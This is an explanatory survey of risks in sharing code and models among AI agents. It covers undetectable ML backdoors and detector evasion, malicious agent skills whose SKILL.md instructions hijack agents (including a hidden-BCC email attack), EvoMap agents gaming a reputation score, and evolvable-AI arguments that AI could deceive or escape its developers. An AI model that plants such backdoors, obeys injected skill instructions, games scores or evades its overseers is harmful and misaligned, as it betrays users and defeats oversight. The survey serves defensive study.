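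### Hiding the trigger with cryptography

Anyone can read the secret number in the billing function's code. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a producer can avoid exposing a secret this way. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the classifier on cases the company hasn't seen and finds it accurate. But the company can secretly charge applicants to change a few unimportant details of their applications, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves their loans.

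Their most general construction uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The altered classifier contains only the public key. It treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest, and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Someone who reads the classifier can therefore learn how to recognise a trigger but not how to make one.

This works for any classifier if *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on that assumption. If it holds, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. This is *black-box* undetectability, meaning that an inspector who can only run the classifier on chosen inputs cannot tell the two apart. But a *white-box* inspector, who can see the code and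 all the numbers in it, may well notice that a loan classifier contains a signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it.

For two simple kinds of neural network, they proved that even a white-box inspector cannot detect the backdoor in any feasible amount of time.

| | Any classifier | Random Fourier features | Random ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Unrestricted | One hidden layer of cosines | One hidden layer that replaces negative values with zero |
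| What the inspector may use | Answers to chosen inputs | All the weights and the training data | All the weights and the training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids in many dimensions) are infeasible | Finding a faint hidden pattern in random data is infeasible |
| Can someone who has seen a trigger make others? | No | Yes | Yes |

In both networks, the first layer consists of random numbers that training does not change. The producer can run the exact training method the client asked for, on the client's own data, and tamper only with those random numbers. Even a mathematical proof that the producer had run the training correctly would then not reveal the backdoor, unless the client had supplied the random numbers or had some way to check that they were random.

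These theorems do not show that any existing model contains a backdoor, and they apply only to inspectors with limited computing power. They also depend on unproven assumptions, though refuting the one about lattices would break much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. The most important gap in 2022 was that Goldwasser and colleagues had no white-box result for the deep networks people actually use, in which training adjusts the weights of many layers. They also left open whether one backdoor could be both invisible to white-box inspectors and impossible for others to copy.

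### Closer to the networks in use

Later work has narrowed the first of those gaps. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. This extends white-box undetectability to much larger networks in theory, but such constructions are still far from practical, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The 2026 paper describes backdoors in deep networks that no detection method can find, even with unlimited computing power.

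Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, added backdoors to image classifiers that were already trained. The attack makes small changes to the weights in the final layers and hides them in random noise. Across three network designs and three image collections, the altered classifiers assigned between 60.8% and 99.6% of images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen category. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, averaging 0.12 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect detection), although one reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings.

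Accuracy on normal images fell by very different amounts. A vision transformer, a more recent design, fell from 97.5% to 97.3% on one image collection, which a user would hardly notice. ResNet-18, an older design, fell from 94.3% to 85.2% on another. A host with the original model would probably notice the larger drop, but someone who downloads only the altered model has no earlier figure to compare it with.

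Choudhary and colleagues proved that detecting their backdoor is at least as hard as finding the faint pattern in random data, the same problem that protects the backdoor in random ReLU networks. The proof compares a model that contains noise and a backdoor with one that contains only noise, not with the original model. A host that could recognise the noise could therefore refuse every model that has it. This would also turn away some harmless models, and how many depends on how often ordinary weights look like they contain the noise.

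A direct comparison with ordinary models is difficult because nobody has an exact mathematical description of how training distributes a network's weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which adapts the 2022 ideas to modern networks in another way, acknowledges that it lacks a full white-box proof and cites this missing description as the likely obstacle.

### A limit on attackers who supply only data

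Some attackers can't change a model's weights and can only add examples to someone else's training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels on such examples, the backdoor can't have the protection of a digital signature. The trained model reacts to triggers it has never seen, so it must have learned the rule from the attacker's examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

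Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers and 10,000 harmless lists, the attacker's models told new triggers from harmless lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attacker's models partly memorised their training examples, but both sides' models scored about 50% on new lists, the same as guessing.

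This result gives limited reassurance to a host that receives a finished program, because the theorem assumes that the defender already has a fair sample of triggers, and a host usually hasn't seen any. The theorem also doesn't cover a producer who writes the weights directly, and it doesn't apply to Choudhary's attack or any of the backdoors of 2022.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A host may be able to get correct answers from a program even if it can't tell whether the program has a backdoor. The billing function shows how. Charges for data add up, so the charge for a whole transfer equals the charge for one part plus the charge for the rest. The host can divide each transfer at a random point, run the function on both parts and add the results:

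| | Bytes | Charge, in billionths of a cent |
|---|---|---|
| Random part | 1,830,264,955,012 | 5,490,794,865,036 |
| The rest | 3,169,735,463,261 | 9,509,206,389,783 |
| Whole transfer | 5,000,000,418,273 | 15,000,001,254,819 |

The customer with the secret number now pays the full $150. The backdoor still works if one of the parts happens to equal the secret number, which leaves the other part empty, but the chance of that is 2 in 5 trillion. The host hasn't read the program and doesn't know whether anything was wrong with it.

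*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of defence to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any. The researchers developed the defence from 1980s work on programs that correct their own mistakes. They also explain why the simple version can fail. An attacker who expected that version could corrupt the charge for every transfer below 6 terabytes. Only about one in three million 64-bit numbers is that small, so a test on a few thousand random inputs would probably miss the corruption. But both parts of the customer's transfer would fall in the corrupted range.

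For functions whose true values lie close to a straight line, or its equivalent with more input variables, their solution has the host choose two random points in line with the input it cares about. Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range, so the attacker can't corrupt most of these points without ruining the function's overall accuracy. The host evaluates the function at both points and extends the line to the input. It repeats this several times and takes the median. The number of evaluations doesn't grow with the number of input variables, so this can take much less computation than training a new model. Small errors do grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables, although a more elaborate version reduces this when the true values contain only harmless noise.

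Goldwasser and colleagues found similar methods for polynomials and for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. The guarantee holds if the correct answers follow one of these kinds of function and the program is accurate on most inputs, which the host can test. Because it requires nothing else of the program, it covers any backdoor, including undetectable ones. But nobody has shown that the correct labels for photographs or replies to questions follow such a function, so these methods don't yet protect the models people download most.

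Other ways to remove backdoors apply to more models but offer weaker guarantees. One is to add random noise to each input and average the answers. The 2022 paper showed that this can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is larger than the change that triggers it, so the host has to know the size of that change in advance. According to the 2024 paper, the method is ineffective against a malicious producer, who can corrupt all the inputs around a chosen one.

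Another option is to train the model a little more on clean data. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 80.4% to 3.1% for one combination of network and images, but left it above 99% for two others. Normal accuracy recovered quickly even where the backdoor survived, so a user could easily think the training had worked. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a producer could rebuild any neural network so that the usual method of training never changes its weights, though a host that noticed its training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

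### Model files that can run code

Trained neural networks are the largest practical case of sharing nothing but numbers. A large language model has billions of these numbers, called weights. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, a public repository, and others can download it immediately.

Just opening such a file used to be dangerous. Many models came in *pickle*, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can make Python call almost any function. A file that supposedly held only weights could start a program or delete the user's documents as it loaded, before anyone ran the network.

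Hugging Face developed the *safetensors* format to prevent this. A safetensors file has three parts:

1. An eight-byte number gives the length of the header.
2. The header lists each array of weights, with its name, its type of number, its dimensions and its position in the file.
3. The rest of the file contains the weights themselves.

The loader checks that the positions make sense and copies the numbers into memory. The format cannot express a function call, so it restricts data the way a closed language restricts programs. The host still depends on the loader to handle those positions correctly.

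Weights don't specify what to calculate with them, so the host also needs code that multiplies and adds them in the right order. If the model has a well-known design, the host can use its own copy of that code. But some publishers supply Python code with their weights, and a host that runs it is again running a stranger's program with all the permissions of its own account.

Other formats store the calculation as a graph, in which each node is an operation and the connections show where its results go. In TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the operations include reading and writing files, because developers use the same kind of graph to load training examples and save a model's progress as they use for the mathematics. A TensorFlow graph from a stranger can therefore have side effects, and the host has to check its operations against an allowlist, as it would for any other program.

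None of these checks tests how the model behaves. A safetensors loader accepts any weights of the right type and number, and a network with any weights only multiplies, adds and compares numbers. Choudhary's altered classifiers differ from the originals only in the values of some weights, so a check of the format or the operations would accept both. A bank that downloads a loan classifier in this format can be fairly confident that opening the file won't damage its computers. It can also measure the classifier's accuracy on its own past cases, but those are unlikely to include a trigger that a future applicant may have paid for.

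## What happens when agents share code automatically and at scale?

So far, each host has dealt with one program from one producer. When thousands of agents automatically publish programs to a shared pool and copy from it, the programs and their producers also affect one another. The pool can then fill up with programs that cheat or are useless, even if every host is safe from every program in it.

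### Parasites inside a virtual computer

The ecologist Thomas Ray saw something like this in Tierra, a system he built around 1990 to study evolution. He put a short program into a block of computer memory and let it copy itself. Random errors altered some copies. Once the memory was nearly full, the system removed programs, starting with those that were old or made many errors.

Tierra's programs ran only on a virtual computer, software that imitates a processor, with its own language of 32 instructions. The real computer handled them only as data, so they were no more dangerous than a text file. Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that are hard to eradicate because they keep changing.

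Inside the virtual computer, each program had its own block of memory, which no other program could overwrite. But other programs could read its instructions and even run them, and evolution soon made use of this:

1. The original program had 80 instructions and found its own parts by searching for short patterns. The pattern 1110 marked its end, and 1100 marked the routine that copied it.
2. A one-bit error could turn 1100 into 1110. The altered program then mistook the start of its copying routine for its own end, and measured its length as 45 instructions.
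3. It therefore copied only 45 instructions, so its offspring had no copying routine and could not reproduce alone.
4. When the offspring looked for the missing routine, it searched the surrounding memory as well. If it found a neighbour's routine, it ran that and copied itself.

Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Programs that resisted them came next, followed by parasites that got past the resistance. Some programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran such a program's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's stored location and size with the program's, and from then on the parasite spent its processor time copying that program.

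The virtual computer kept all of this from affecting the real one, but it did not stop programs in the pool from living off one another. Whether that matters depends on what the pool is for. Ray wanted diversity, and parasites helped: in one experiment, 16 sizes of program survived with a parasite present and only eight without it. Someone using the pool to find useful programs would consider the parasites a waste of processor time.

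A pool of pure functions, each with its own memory, would rule out this kind of parasite. No function could run another's instructions, and none could copy itself, because making a copy is a side effect. The hosts would do all the copying, so a function would spread by doing well under whatever rule they used to choose which functions to copy.

### A market that pays for publishing

EvoMap, an online network for AI agents, has such a rule. An agent that solves a task can publish the solution to a central server called the Hub, where other agents can find it. The published items are called assets, and there are two main kinds. A *Gene* is a general guide to a type of problem, including the tests a solution must pass, and a *Capsule* is a specific solution, such as a code patch.

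Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behind EvoMap*, collected the Hub's public records over 47 days in February and March 2026. They covered 799,389 Genes, 792,481 Capsules and 128,054 agents. The Hub gives every asset a score out of 100:

score = 0.35 × intrinsic + 0.30 × usage + 0.20 × social + 0.15 × freshness

| Component | What it measures | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Six figures, including the producer's confidence, its run of successes and the size of the change | Producers report five of the six themselves |
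| Usage | How often other agents fetch and successfully reuse the asset | Below a tenth of the maximum for 99% of assets |
| Social | Votes from other agents | No votes for 99% of assets |
| Freshness | Falls if nobody uses the asset | Little variation, because 73% of assets were less than about a month old |

Usage and votes hardly varied, so the top rankings depended largely on the intrinsic component. Assets that score at least 25 are *promoted*, which makes them visible to other agents.

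To find out how easily a producer could inflate the score, Ye and colleagues published Capsules that contained summaries of academic papers and solved no task. They registered new agents to do this and varied only the figures that producers report. The Capsules scored 23.9 on average with the least favourable figures and 40.2 with the most favourable, which was higher than the scores of more than three quarters of all promoted Capsules. The claimed size of the change affected the score most, since the formula rewards small edits. The Hub can't check this claim because producers don't have to upload a full history of their changes.

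Exaggerating the figures raised the score less than these extremes suggest. Useless Capsules with typical figures already scored 38.6, so the best figures added only 1.6 points. The more serious weakness is that the score depended so little on whether a Capsule worked.

Ye and colleagues also found that 98% of the assets had never been fetched by another agent. They blame a credit system that rewards publishing more than usefulness. A producer earns 20 credits when an asset is promoted. Each later use of an asset with a score between 21 and 40 earns 2 credits, so a typical asset would need ten uses to match what its promotion earned. Publishing in bulk is the easier way to earn credits, and the most active 10% of agents accounted for 82.1% of promoted assets. One user described running two AIs to collect credits, one to produce solutions and the other to review and publish them.

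Payment is probably only part of the explanation. Most of the assets were new, and another user complained that the servers were down for 20 hours a day. Many assets were also too specialised to have an obvious second use. When agents did fetch a Capsule, they reused it successfully 97% of the time.

The third finding concerns testing. Ye and colleagues summarise it by saying that over 84% of approved assets passed with empty tests, but the underlying count covers Genes, and most of those had no tests at all:

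| Tests supplied with the Gene | Share of Genes |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% |
| Tests that always pass, such as printing "ok" | 18.2% |
| Tests that might detect a fault | 15.8% |

The researchers identified some of the empty tests by running them in a container without the solution they were meant to test and seeing which ones still passed. Even the 15.8% is an upper limit, because a test that fails without the solution can still miss mistakes in it. Producers write the tests and run them on their own machines, and they lose nothing by leaving them out.

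Ye and colleagues propose that the network check reported changes against the records of Git, a widely used system for tracking versions of code, and run the tests itself. The Git check would expose false claims about the size of a change. Running the tests would catch solutions that fail them, but a producer could still write tests that are too easy, so the Hub or the receiving host would need tests of its own. Neither fix changes the payments, so producers would still earn more from a promotion than from a handful of uses.

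### Skills that attack their users

EvoMap's producers mostly wanted credits, but some producers of *agent skills* try to steal passwords. A skill is a folder that teaches an AI agent to do a task, such as editing presentations. It contains written instructions in a file called SKILL.md and often scripts, which usually run with all the permissions of the user's account.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. Software flagged 4,287 of them for suspicious patterns. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and watched what it did. Two researchers then examined the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

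That is 0.16% of the collection, but it is a minimum. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so the test could miss slower attacks. Liu and colleagues checked a tenth of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the rest would contain about 70 more. Most of the others in the sample contained code that the test never triggered.

The 157 skills contained 632 flaws, of which 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5%, about 54, were in executable files. The rest were mainly in configuration files. A check of executable files alone would miss most of the flaws, but it might still flag many of the skills, because each had four flaws on average.

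The figure also doesn't show what kind of flaws these were. Liu and colleagues class only 209 of the flaws, or 33.1%, as attacks through instructions to the agent. The other 423 are technical attacks, such as downloading and running a program. Since only about 100 flaws were outside SKILL.md, at least 323 of the technical attacks must have been inside it, typically as commands for the agent to run. A check of script files would miss all the flaws in SKILL.md, but a checker that treated those commands as code could examine more than half of them.

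A single producer made 85 of the 157 malicious skills from one template, with each posing as a different brand, and these contained 370 of the flaws. The 8.5% share of flaws in executable files may therefore reflect one campaign more than malicious skills in general. But even if none of that producer's flaws were in executable files, the share for everyone else would be only about 21%.

A check for pure mathematics would have stopped some of these attacks. One skill, called `math-calculator`, contained code that connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the user's machine. Arithmetic needs no network connection, so an allowlist would have rejected the script. But the check would not have stopped an email skill that told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of every message addressed to several people, and added "do NOT ask user permission". The agent already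 had permission to send email, so the attack needed no code. If a host checks a skill's scripts but not the instructions the agent follows, the skill's producer can still use the agent's permissions.

### What scanners miss

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) later built an automatic scanner, described in *SkillsMetric*, that looks for suspicious commands, unusual data and code that sends private information elsewhere. They tested it on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones they had made themselves, mostly by adding attacks to ordinary skills. It caught 93% of the skills that stole data, but only 5 of the 12 that manipulated the agent through written instructions and none of the 11 that destroyed files.

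These samples are small. A scanner that caught one destructive skill in five would still miss all 11 about 9% of the time. But the explanation for the misses is convincing. An attack that deletes a user's projects calls the same function as a script that clears out temporary files, so a scanner for general-purpose skills has to determine the purpose of the deletion. An allowlist for mathematics avoids that problem by blocking every deletion, but it also blocks every skill that has a good reason to delete something.

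Chen and colleagues also say that malicious logic is typically in a skill's scripts, which conflicts with the 84.2% that Liu and colleagues found in SKILL.md. Liu's figure has better support because it comes from a count of confirmed attacks, whereas Chen's survey of 138,133 public skills covered only their SKILL.md files. But one producer accounts for so much of Liu's data that the balance may well differ in other collections.

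A skill's instructions and script can each look harmless but cause harm together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations whose instructions require the agent to run a backup script on the finished file. The script uploads whatever file it receives to an outside server. Backing up and uploading files are both routine, but here they combine to send the user's presentation to a stranger.

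Zhao and colleagues' scanner handles such cases by using a language model to translate the written instructions into simple program steps, such as "read this file" and "send this data". It joins these steps to the code in the scripts and follows the data through both. On a test set of 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, it caught an average of 95.2% of the malicious ones across five language models. It also raised false alarms for about 28 of the harmless ones.

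That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in a real registry. The researchers examined 66,157 skills from ClawHub, another public registry, and confirmed 627 as malicious. If they had relied on the scanner alone, and it had flagged harmless skills as often as in the test, it would have raised more than 15,000 false alarms. Instead, they used the scanner to select candidates, then ran those skills and reviewed them by hand. When an agent installs skills automatically, nobody does that manual review.

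### What a signature can establish

A digital signature works on any file, whether it contains code or instructions. The producer's computer reduces the file to a short string of characters called a *hash*, then uses a secret key to sign the hash. The host calculates the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one character of the file, the check fails.

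A valid signature therefore shows that the file is unchanged and that the signer had the secret key, but the signer may still mean harm, as in the event-stream incident. If a producer on EvoMap signs a claim that its solution has succeeded 300 times in a row, the signature proves who made the claim, but the claim may be false.

Signatures help against impersonation. Liu and colleagues found a near-perfect copy of a genuine presentation skill, with three added lines that made the agent upload the user's files. A host that had the original producer's public key could have rejected the copy. But an agent that just searches a registry for a presentation skill may not have a particular producer's key to check against.

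*Provenance* is a record of where a program came from, such as who produced it, what tools built it and which earlier programs it is based on. When someone finds a harmful program, good provenance lets hosts find the programs based on it and everything else from the same producer. EvoMap was designed to keep such records. It identifies each asset by its hash, has a field for a signature, and is meant to record an event whenever an agent creates or repairs a solution. Yet Ye and colleagues found only 95 of these events alongside nearly 1.6 million Genes and Capsules.

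A record of past behaviour also has limited use if a producer can easily take a new identity. EvoMap gives every new agent a reputation of 50 out of 100 and 200 free credits, so a producer whose reputation has fallen below 50 can return to 50 by registering again.

Even a complete and accurate record of how a program evolved may not explain much. It can list the program's ancestors and the scoring program that selected them, but the host still doesn't know what the program does on untested inputs.

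### Safe alone, unsafe together

Agents that collect modules from many producers will connect them in ways that no producer tested. If one module is allowed to read a customer's file and another is allowed to send messages, neither can leak the file alone, but together they can if the host passes the first module's output to the second. Zhao's presentation skill shows the same problem within one package.

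Pure functions have no authority to combine in this way, but together they can still reveal a secret. Suppose a host has a secret number between 0 and 99 and picks a random number in the same range. One module adds the two and returns the last two digits of the sum. The other returns the random number. If the secret is 42 and the random number is 77, the modules return 19 and 77.

Someone who sees only the 19 learns nothing about the secret, because every secret is equally likely to produce it. The 77 is unrelated to the secret. But someone who sees both numbers can add 100 to 19, subtract 77, and get the secret, 42. A verifier that checked each module separately for leaks would be right to accept both modules.

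Testing modules one at a time can miss new abilities, as well as leaks, that appear only when modules run together. A Tierra parasite reproduced only near a complete program. Ray also split his original program by hand into two incomplete ones, of 46 and 64 instructions, which could reproduce together but not alone.

Testing every combination is impractical, since EvoMap's 792,481 Capsules form about 314 billion pairs alone. Hosts need to rely on properties that still hold when modules are combined. Memory confinement is one such property, because if no module can write outside its own block, running two side by side doesn't change that. Secrecy doesn't always hold, as the two modules show, so the host has to check it for everything an outsider can see.

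### Breeding and open evolution

Tierra and EvoMap differ in who controls the copying. This distinction is central to a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario, selection comes from the surrounding environment rather than from human choices.

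The paper argues that open evolution favours whatever copies itself best, whether or not it is useful to people. *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post on the paper, quotes its claim that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". This can happen without much intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the researchers' example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of far more intelligent animals.

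Imperfect controls on reproduction can make matters worse. Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, and a control that stops most AI systems from copying themselves would similarly favour those that evade it. The paper therefore calls for reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control. That would be hard to reconcile with Chlipala's proposed market, in which agents copy modules from one another, even from rivals.

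They also see a danger in developers selecting AI systems for intelligence, which may help a system deceive its developers or escape from them. Breeding cattle for milk and meat, by contrast, doesn't make the animals harder to control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge complicated systems only by how they behave, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

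Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close it is. They reply that AI systems have already copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that this did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes open evolution possible.

Tierra supports the claim that parasites can arise in a very simple system. But Ray designed its language so that programs could survive random changes, and he notes that a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it. Language models weaken that obstacle because they can make sensible changes to ordinary code. EvoMap's users and agents cheated by exploiting the payment rules, which is not the kind of cheating the paper predicts. Too few assets were reused there for much evolution to take place.

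Shared pure functions would start out closer to breeding, because they can't copy themselves. That would change if agents copied them automatically according to a score that producers can manipulate, because nobody would then be meaningfully choosing which functions get copied, even though people wrote the scoring rule. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls. For a code pool, regulators could start by measuring how often agents copy programs without human approval, how often they modify the copies, and whether the modified versions spread.

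## What would have to be verified for shared code to be safe to use?

A host that asks for a proof has to decide what the proof should establish. In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, Chlipala describes three kinds of requirement, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

- **Isolation.** The program doesn't interfere with the rest of the system. In particular, it uses only the memory it was given access to.
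- **Side-channel security.** The program doesn't reveal secrets through its running time, or through the machine's electrical and magnetic emissions.
- **Functional correctness.** The program computes exactly the function that its specification names.

The requirements near the end of the list take much more effort to verify. The compiler of a language such as Rust checks memory safety largely by itself, but a proof of correctness usually needs insights about the code that even other programmers would miss. A stronger requirement doesn't necessarily include the weaker ones, so the host has to require each guarantee it needs.

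| What the program does | Which guarantee rules it out |
|---|---|
| Overwrites data next to its own memory | Isolation |
| Always returns 5, but takes longer if a secret digit is 1 | Side-channel security |
| Bills every customer correctly except one who knows a secret number | Functional correctness |
| Bills every customer by a price formula that the company wrote down wrongly | None |

### Evolved code with a proof of correctness

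CryptOpt, which Chlipala worked on, searches for fast cryptographic code and is the best example of evolved programs that meet the strongest requirement. Secure web connections depend on arithmetic with very large whole numbers. In Curve25519, a common method, the numbers have about 255 binary digits, and the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. Processors handle 64 binary digits at a time, so one such multiplication takes about 170 instructions. Experts used to write these instructions by hand, and some of their mistakes made the software insecure.

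A compiler called Fiat Cryptography automated most of this work. Its developers proved a set of general routines correct, and the compiler adapts them to whichever prime the user chooses. The proof also covers this adaptation. The compiler outputs a list of additions, multiplications and similar operations, without loops or branches. *Formalization of security* (2026) notes that its output has replaced several unverified routines in BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library, and all major web browsers now use code from Fiat Cryptography.

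An ordinary compiler still had to turn the list into processor instructions. That step had no proof, and the resulting code was slower than the best hand-written versions. Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023), in *CryptOpt*, replaced the ordinary compiler with a random search:

1. The search puts the operations in a random order, making sure that each comes after the ones it depends on, and picks a suitable instruction for each at random.
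2. It makes one change, either moving an operation to another permitted place or swapping an instruction for an equivalent one.
3. It runs the old and new versions many times on the actual processor and compares their median times.
4. It keeps the new version unless it is slower, and returns to step 2.

The result depends heavily on the starting point, so the search tries 20 random starts with 1,000 changes each, then continues from the best one for another 180,000 changes.

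Kuepper and colleagues illustrate the process with a program that computes Z² + (Y + Z) × X + Z. Two changes shorten it from 17 instructions to 11. When the sum of two 64-digit numbers has a 65th digit, the processor stores that digit where the next addition overwrites it, so the original program had to copy the digit elsewhere and fetch it later. Moving one addition one place earlier let the program use the digit immediately. The other change replaced an instruction that needed preparation with one that didn't. A programmer could spot both improvements in 17 instructions, but the real routines have up to 1,281, and the best arrangement differs between processors.

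### Why the search and the checker fit together

A checker then compares the winning program with Fiat Cryptography's original list. It runs both on symbols instead of numbers and records the formula for each result. It sorts the terms, so `x + y` and `y + x` give the same formula. It also has rules for less obvious equivalences, such as multiplying a number by 8 and shifting it three binary places to the left. It accepts the winner only if the final formulas match.

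No checker can recognise every pair of equivalent programs, and this one rejects a correct program if proving the equivalence would need a rule it lacks. Kuepper and colleagues therefore designed the search and the checker together, so that the search makes only changes that the checker's rules cover. The checker should then accept every program the search selects, unless the search contains a bug. Since the search never introduces a branch or calculates an address from the data, the checker can leave out the most complicated parts of general verification tools. This made it simple enough to prove correct in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

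If a bug in the search changed what a program computes, the formulas would no longer match. The search also can't adapt to weaknesses in the checker, because the checker examines only the finished program. Checking takes from under a tenth of a second to about five minutes, depending on the routine.

Kuepper and colleagues also tried STOKE, an older search program whose random changes can alter what the code computes. In three days it produced no correct routines from scratch. When it started from compiled code, it improved one routine, which was still 73% slower than CryptOpt's version. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because STOKE works only with old compilers and doesn't support an instruction that several of the routines used. But the result fits the explanation that ruling out incorrect programs in advance makes the search much easier.

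Across 18 routines and ten types of processor, CryptOpt's code was on average 1.74 times as fast as the output of GCC, a standard compiler, and 1.40 times as fast as that of Clang, another one. The gains varied a great deal:

| Multiplication routine | Speed relative to GCC | Speed relative to Clang |
|---|---|---|
| secp256k1, used by Bitcoin | 2.62 | 1.80 |
| P-256 | 2.61 | 1.70 |
| Curve25519 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
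| P-521 | 0.97 | 1.30 |

The advantage nearly disappears against expert-tuned code. A complete Curve25519 calculation in OpenSSL took 455,000 processor cycles with its hand-written routines and 461,000 with CryptOpt's. For Bitcoin's curve, CryptOpt's version took 527,000 cycles, compared with 547,000 for hand-written assembly and 530,000 for compiled C. CryptOpt set its speed records on recent Intel processors, and Kuepper and colleagues expect experts to catch up once they have tuned their code for those chips. The main benefit is that a host can get code for a new processor within a day or two, without an expert's help, that runs at roughly expert speed and comes with a proof.

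The theorem about the checker covers correctness and isolation, meaning that an accepted program puts the right answer in the right place and leaves all other memory unchanged. It does not cover timing. Kuepper and colleagues argue separately that the programs do not leak secrets through timing, because the programs never use a secret to choose a branch or an address and the search preserves this property.

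Other researchers have used the approach for code with loops. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) describes 19,000 lines of proofs that 15 optimised cryptographic routines compute the same results as the originals. Most of the optimisation came from SLOTHY, an automatic tool that rearranges instructions for a particular ARM processor and made some operations up to 38% faster.

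All of these projects began with a program known to be correct, and the search only had to make it faster. Most evolved programs, such as AutoML-Zero's image classifiers, have no correct version to match.

### Checking each action instead of the code

*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a design that doesn't require proof about the generated code. It considers device drivers, which turn an operating system's requests into commands for hardware such as a disk. If a language model rewrites a driver for every machine and new workload, each version would need its own proof. A single bad command can also destroy data permanently, so it is no use waiting to see whether a version works correctly.

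In their design, the driver can only propose commands. A *mediator*, which is fixed trusted code that alone can cause side effects, checks each proposal and then carries it out or refuses it. Suppose the driver tries to write to the wrong part of a disk:

1. The operating system asks for eight blocks of data from memory area B to go to disk addresses 100 to 107. The mediator keeps this request and passes it to the driver.
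2. The driver asks which places in the disk's queue are free. The mediator replies and includes a token that is valid for one proposal.
3. The driver proposes writing eight blocks from B to the disk, starting at address 200.
4. The mediator compares the proposal with the request. Because 200 is not 100, it refuses, and the disk receives nothing.

Other safeguards would probably miss this mistake. Hardware that restricts which memory a device can use would allow it, because B is the correct memory area. A general safety rule for disks would also allow the mistake, because address 200 exists. Ordinary tests might never trigger the fault.

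The mediator can make this check because the request determines everything about the correct command except its place in the queue, which the driver can choose. Hu and colleagues list six conditions for such a design to work, and use file systems to show how the first few can fail. A file system turns operations such as creating a folder into writes to individual disk blocks, and a mediator with access only to those writes would have too little information to check them.

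| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Each effect shows which operation it belongs to | Changing a block could mean creating, deleting or renaming a folder |
| Observable inputs | The mediator sees everything that the specification depends on | A block write doesn't show which user asked for it |
| Correlatability | The mediator can group effects by operation and put them in order | Writes from several operations arrive mixed together |
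| Completeness | Every effect passes through the mediator | The driver shares memory with the host and changes it directly |
| Enumerable outcomes | The specification lists every possible result | The device returns a result that isn't on the list |
| Explicit durability | Making data permanent is a separate command | The disk reports success, but a power cut erases the data |

Legibility, observable inputs and correlatability depend on where the designer places the mediator. All three conditions are met if it receives the request to create a folder instead of the resulting block writes. Meeting the other conditions takes careful engineering.

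This is a position paper, and Hu and colleagues have not implemented the design, proved anything about it or measured its speed. The design's advantage is that the mediator stays the same when the driver changes. They do not claim that a host would have to trust less software than with verified code. Even with a perfect mediator, the driver could fail to do its job by proposing nothing or always picking the worst permitted option.

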